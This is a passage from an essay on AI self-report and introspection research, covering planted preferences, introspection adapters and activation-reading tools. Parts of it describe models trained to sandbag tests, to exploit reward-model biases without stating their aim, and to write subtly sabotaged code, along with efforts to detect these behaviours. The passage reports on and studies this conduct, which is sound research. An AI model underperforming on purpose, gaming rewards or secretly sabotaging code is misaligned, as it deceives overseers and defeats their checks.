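Testers must also choose what counts as "absent". Singh and colleagues added prompt-only trials to Lindsey's test, in which they told the model, "You are obsessed with X. Everything you want to say somehow relates to X." Even when the possible answers included manipulation through text, Llama-3.1-70B performed near chance and favoured the answer that someone had altered its activations, while Qwen-3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

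For Llama, then, a report of an injected thought may be good evidence that the conversation isn't ordinary, but almost no evidence about whether a prompt or a change to the activations is responsible. People trying to explain Grok's fixation in 2025 needed to distinguish between those two causes.

### Can a model describe what training has taught it?

Training is a more realistic way to plant a cause, since most of a model's habits come from training. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a tendency, such as taking risks, without naming it. When they asked such a model how it tended to choose between two lotteries, it answered "risk-seeking". A model they trained on insecure code could report that its code was insecure. The models could not have inferred these answers from the conversation, because it contained no examples of the behaviour.

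"Risk-seeking" is a broad description, and a model that guessed between seeking and avoiding risk would often be right. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, therefore planted something much more specific. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Every option had five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. A character chose the option with the higher score:

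$$\text{score} = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + w_3 x_3 + w_4 x_4 + w_5 x_5$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight on an attribute and $x_i$ is how much of it the option has, on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for floor area, 40 for natural light and zero for everything else. A flat that scores 1 for area and 0.5 for light gets −80 + 20 = −60. A small, dark flat that scores 0.25 on both gets −20 + 10 = −10, so Macbeth chooses the second flat. Someone relying on common sense would not have predicted this choice, which is why the researchers used random weights.

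The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The weights never appeared in the training data. They then had the models make new choices and used these to estimate the weights each model was using. In separate conversations, they asked how heavily the model was weighing each attribute. The table shows the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match.

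| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and weights the model used | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights used and weights the model reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Weights used and weights reported by the original model, without the planted preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Weights used and weights reported, after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The third row is the control that the Golden Gate demo lacked. The original models could not guess the weights, so the trained models' answers must have depended on what they had learned. The reports were still rough, since a correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the weights, and any single reported weight could be far off.

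Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, and the models' reports about the other half became more accurate. The models also got better at reporting preferences that nobody had planted, with correlations rising from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The best published correlation for people in similar tasks is about 0.80.

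### Accurate, but because of the state?

These results don't show how the models came to give accurate reports. Betley's group suggested that the behaviour and the report may be "two different effects of the same training data", as quoted in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. Training on risky choices might make a model choose riskily and, separately, make "risk-seeking" a likely answer to questions about itself. This would be causal bypassing through training instead of steering. Plunkett and colleagues accept that their experiments don't rule this out.

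A model may need very little to predict its own answers accurately. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give particular random words as the first or second word of its answers, then asked it what its first or second word would probably be. The model learned to predict these words without being trained to predict them, but it could choose only from the 50 words used in training. If training has made a word likely after a certain question, that word may simply remain likely when someone asks about the question.

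Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, offer some evidence that a model can acquire preferences well before it can describe them accurately. They repeated the experiment with Alibaba's open Qwen3 models and saved copies during training. After 1,000 steps, the 32-billion-weight model's choices already matched the planted preferences well, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. By step 3,000 the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Between those steps, the model was trained only on more choices, with no examples of reports.

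The smaller models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report the planted preferences. Those with 4 and 8 billion weights tended to report preferences opposite to the ones their choices showed, and the researchers don't know why.

Atkinson and colleagues suspect that a model can report a preference only if it stores that preference in layers early enough for its existing machinery for describing things to use. When they removed parts of the training layer by layer, they found that the model that reported accurately relied on layers 5 or 6 places earlier than the one that reported inaccurately. They then took a smaller model that had failed to report its preferences and trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, and its reports became markedly more accurate. The second experiment supports their idea more strongly, because the researchers chose where the model could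 store the preferences and the reports changed.

They also looked for a way to tell whether a report depends on the same internals as the behaviour. They made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair were trained on the same character, but one reported accurately and the other didn't. For every model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to its choices and to its reports. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between these two patterns of contributions was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones.

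This check doesn't require anyone to read or believe the report. But the two groups' scores overlap, so the check can't yet establish which group a single model belongs to. An accurate reporter with a low score could be what the paper calls a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through an unrelated process.

### A planted habit of mentioning tidal pools

The nearest trained equivalent to Golden Gate Claude is a model that refers to tidal pools in any context. It is one of hundreds that Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made for *Introspection Adapters* by training copies of the same model to have different known behaviours. Others always recommended the cheapest house or added spelling mistakes when asked to correct them. The researchers asked the models general questions, such as whether they had any unusual characteristics, which are much more neutral than Rice's "Why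 are you obsessed?"

Qwen3 models of three sizes, up to 14 billion weights, described their planted behaviours, including topic habits, less than 10% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues then trained an "introspection adapter", a small set of extra weights that makes any of the copies describe what it has learned. With the adapter, the largest Qwen3 model correctly described 77.3% of behaviours that were not in the adapter's training data.

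Even a very simple adapter, a constant vector added at one layer, more than doubled the rate of correct reports. This suggests the models already contained much of the information but rarely used it when describing themselves.

The adapter can also cause false reports. With it, even an unmodified model often reports habits from the adapter's training set. When the researchers applied an adapter to two models that another team had trained to underperform deliberately on tests, 33.0% of the replies mentioned this kind of behaviour, compared with 15.8% of replies from comparable models that didn't do it. The evidence ratio is therefore about 2, which justifies a closer look but is too low to support a conclusion.

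In another test, the team used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. The trained model had 52 known habits, all serving that aim. With the adapter, it reported 16 of them, compared with 2 without it, but it never stated the aim. A list of correctly reported habits can therefore leave out the reason for them, which is what someone investigating a fixation like OpenAI's goblins would most need.

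Habits that appear only in certain situations may be even harder for a model to report. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites earlier work in which models became worse at describing a trained behaviour when it depended on a trigger.

### Could an outsider have given the same answer?

A model's self-report can be true without reflecting any special knowledge. If a stranger could have given the same answer from the conversation alone, the model's statement adds little.

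Singh and colleagues found this problem in experiments that seemed to show models reading their own activations. In one experiment, other researchers sorted sentences into two groups by the activations each one produced in the model. Those researchers then showed the model some labelled sentences and had it label new ones, which it did well. Singh and colleagues gave the same task to a simple classifier that saw only the model's initial representation of each word, before any layer had processed it, and the classifier did at least as well as the model. In a related test, they used labels that came from the activations but were unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always choosing the more common label.

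In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour did so more accurately than other models trained on the same data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. A model could do this by working out internally what it would answer and then describing that answer, so the result shows that it can predict its behaviour, but not that it knows the causes.

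Models in everyday use seem to do worse. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) concludes that what they write about themselves is generic, and that nothing in ordinary training favours an accurate self-description. A generic description can still look accurate, because models behave alike in many ways. The researchers therefore used a measure on which models differ: how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when "yes" is the endorsing answer than when "no" is. For example, if a model endorses taking risks 80% of the time when that means answering "yes" and 60% when it means answering "no", the gap is 20 points (the figures are invented). Models agree about equally often overall, but one model's gaps are hardly related to another's, so a model can't predict its own by describing a typical chatbot.

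Golden Gate Claude's statement that it had no obsession "as an artificial intelligence" was generic in this sense. Almost any chatbot of its time might have written it, with or without a clamp, so the statement's evidence ratio was probably close to 1.

### Reading the activations instead

Researchers can also look for a state without asking the model. In July 2026 Anthropic published a method called the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It uses the same word directions that the researchers injected into Claude Sonnet 4.5, with one vector $\mathbf{v}_w$, averaged over 1,000 texts, for each word $w$ in the vocabulary. To read an activation $\mathbf{x}$, they score every word, roughly as

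$$\text{score}(w) \approx \mathbf{v}_w \cdot \mathbf{x}$$

and look at the words with the highest scores. These are words that the activation would tend to make the model write if the occasion arose, even if it is writing something else.

Anthropic used the bridge as an example again in a company video described in Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder*. In the video, researchers told Claude to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying an unrelated sentence. Claude copied the sentence, and the words the researchers read from its activations included "bridge" and "California".

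The paper describes the same test with citrus fruit on Claude Sonnet 4.5. While the model was copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly, "orange" was the top reading at a range of layers partway through the word "crookedly".

In the control condition, where the instructions didn't mention the concept, it almost never appeared in the readings. But it also appeared, though less often, when the researchers told the model to ignore it, and just mentioning it in the prompt could have nearly as much effect as telling the model to concentrate on it. A reading of "bridge" is therefore good evidence that the topic is active in the model, but much weaker evidence that the model is following an instruction to think about it.

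The researchers also checked that the words they read from the model affect what it reports. They asked Claude to think of a sport and name it. Just before it answered, the top reading was "soccer". When they replaced the soccer pattern with the one for rugby, Claude named rugby.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) includes a test that closely follows the planted-cause method. The researchers read the activations of a model whose training by colleagues had led it to write subtly sabotaged code. When the model began answering an ordinary coding request, they found "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" in its activations, even though the answer looked unremarkable. They found no such words in an unmodified model. This single example doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that activations can contain signs of a planted behaviour that the text doesn't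 reveal.

The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the patterns it reads make up less than a tenth of the model's activity. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in those patterns, Claude misnamed the language of a Spanish passage but could still continue it in fluent Spanish. Information can therefore affect what a model writes without passing through the patterns that the lens reads.

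If someone had used the lens on Golden Gate Claude, "bridge" would very probably have ranked near the top, because the clamp made the model so likely to write about it. That would have confirmed the topic but not the cause, since a system prompt with instructions to discuss bridges might well produce the same reading. A better way to find the clamp would be to run the same text through an ordinary copy of the model and compare the activations, because a feature stuck at one value on every token would be easy to notice.

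Another method describes a model's activations in whole sentences. People still have to interpret the results of tools like sparse autoencoders, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The activation is harder to rebuild if the description leaves out too much.

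But a language model writes these descriptions too, and it can also be wrong. According to the commentary *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the descriptions can contain false claims and vary with the layer, so even a recurring theme needs independent confirmation. Researchers can also use planted causes to test a translator, by running it on models whose hidden behaviour they already know.

### How far does the 2024 case generalise?

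The most serious objection to drawing lessons from Golden Gate Claude is that no ordinary model has a feature stuck at an extreme value. Anthropic's clamp may have damaged the model's ability to describe anything, including itself. Later experiments answer part of this objection by showing that self-reports can fail without extreme steering. The models that Shenoy and colleagues trained had no clamp, yet they rarely described the behaviour planted in them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had not been altered, gave a wrong description of how it did addition.

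Steering doesn't always prevent an accurate report. Other researchers trained only a steering vector to make a model seek risks, and the model could still describe the tendency. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a single steering vector could largely reproduce both a trained behaviour and the model's awareness of it. Adding such a vector is much the same operation as Anthropic's clamp. The self-reports may differ because of the strength of the steering or the choice of vector, since training selects a vector that produces a pattern of decisions, while Anthropic selected one that represented a landmark.

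The objection still applies to Golden Gate Claude's strangest statements, its denials of words that were in plain view. None of the training studies tested for similar denials. Researchers could test for them on an open model by raising a clamp in small steps and counting false denials at each strength, along with errors on simple questions about unrelated text. If both rose together, general damage would be the likely explanation.

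Claude 3 Sonnet is an old model, and newer models may be more capable of accurate self-reports but still not give them when a user asks an ordinary question. Newer Claude models can sometimes detect an injected concept before they mention it, which nobody showed in the 2024 demo. Size also seems to matter, because only the largest Qwen3 model that Atkinson and colleagues trained learned to report its planted preferences. But *Strangers to Themselves*, from September 2026, still found generic self-descriptions in deployed models.

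Later experiments, however, can't make up for the fact that the demo's surviving transcripts were selected. Plunkett and colleagues asked about all 100 characters and left out only invalid replies, so users saving the funniest answers can't explain their results. Their figures, and those of Shenoy and colleagues, show that inaccurate self-reports are common enough to appear without such selection, but not how often Golden Gate Claude's were false. Measuring that would require a fair sample of the original conversations, which only Anthropic could provide, if it kept them.
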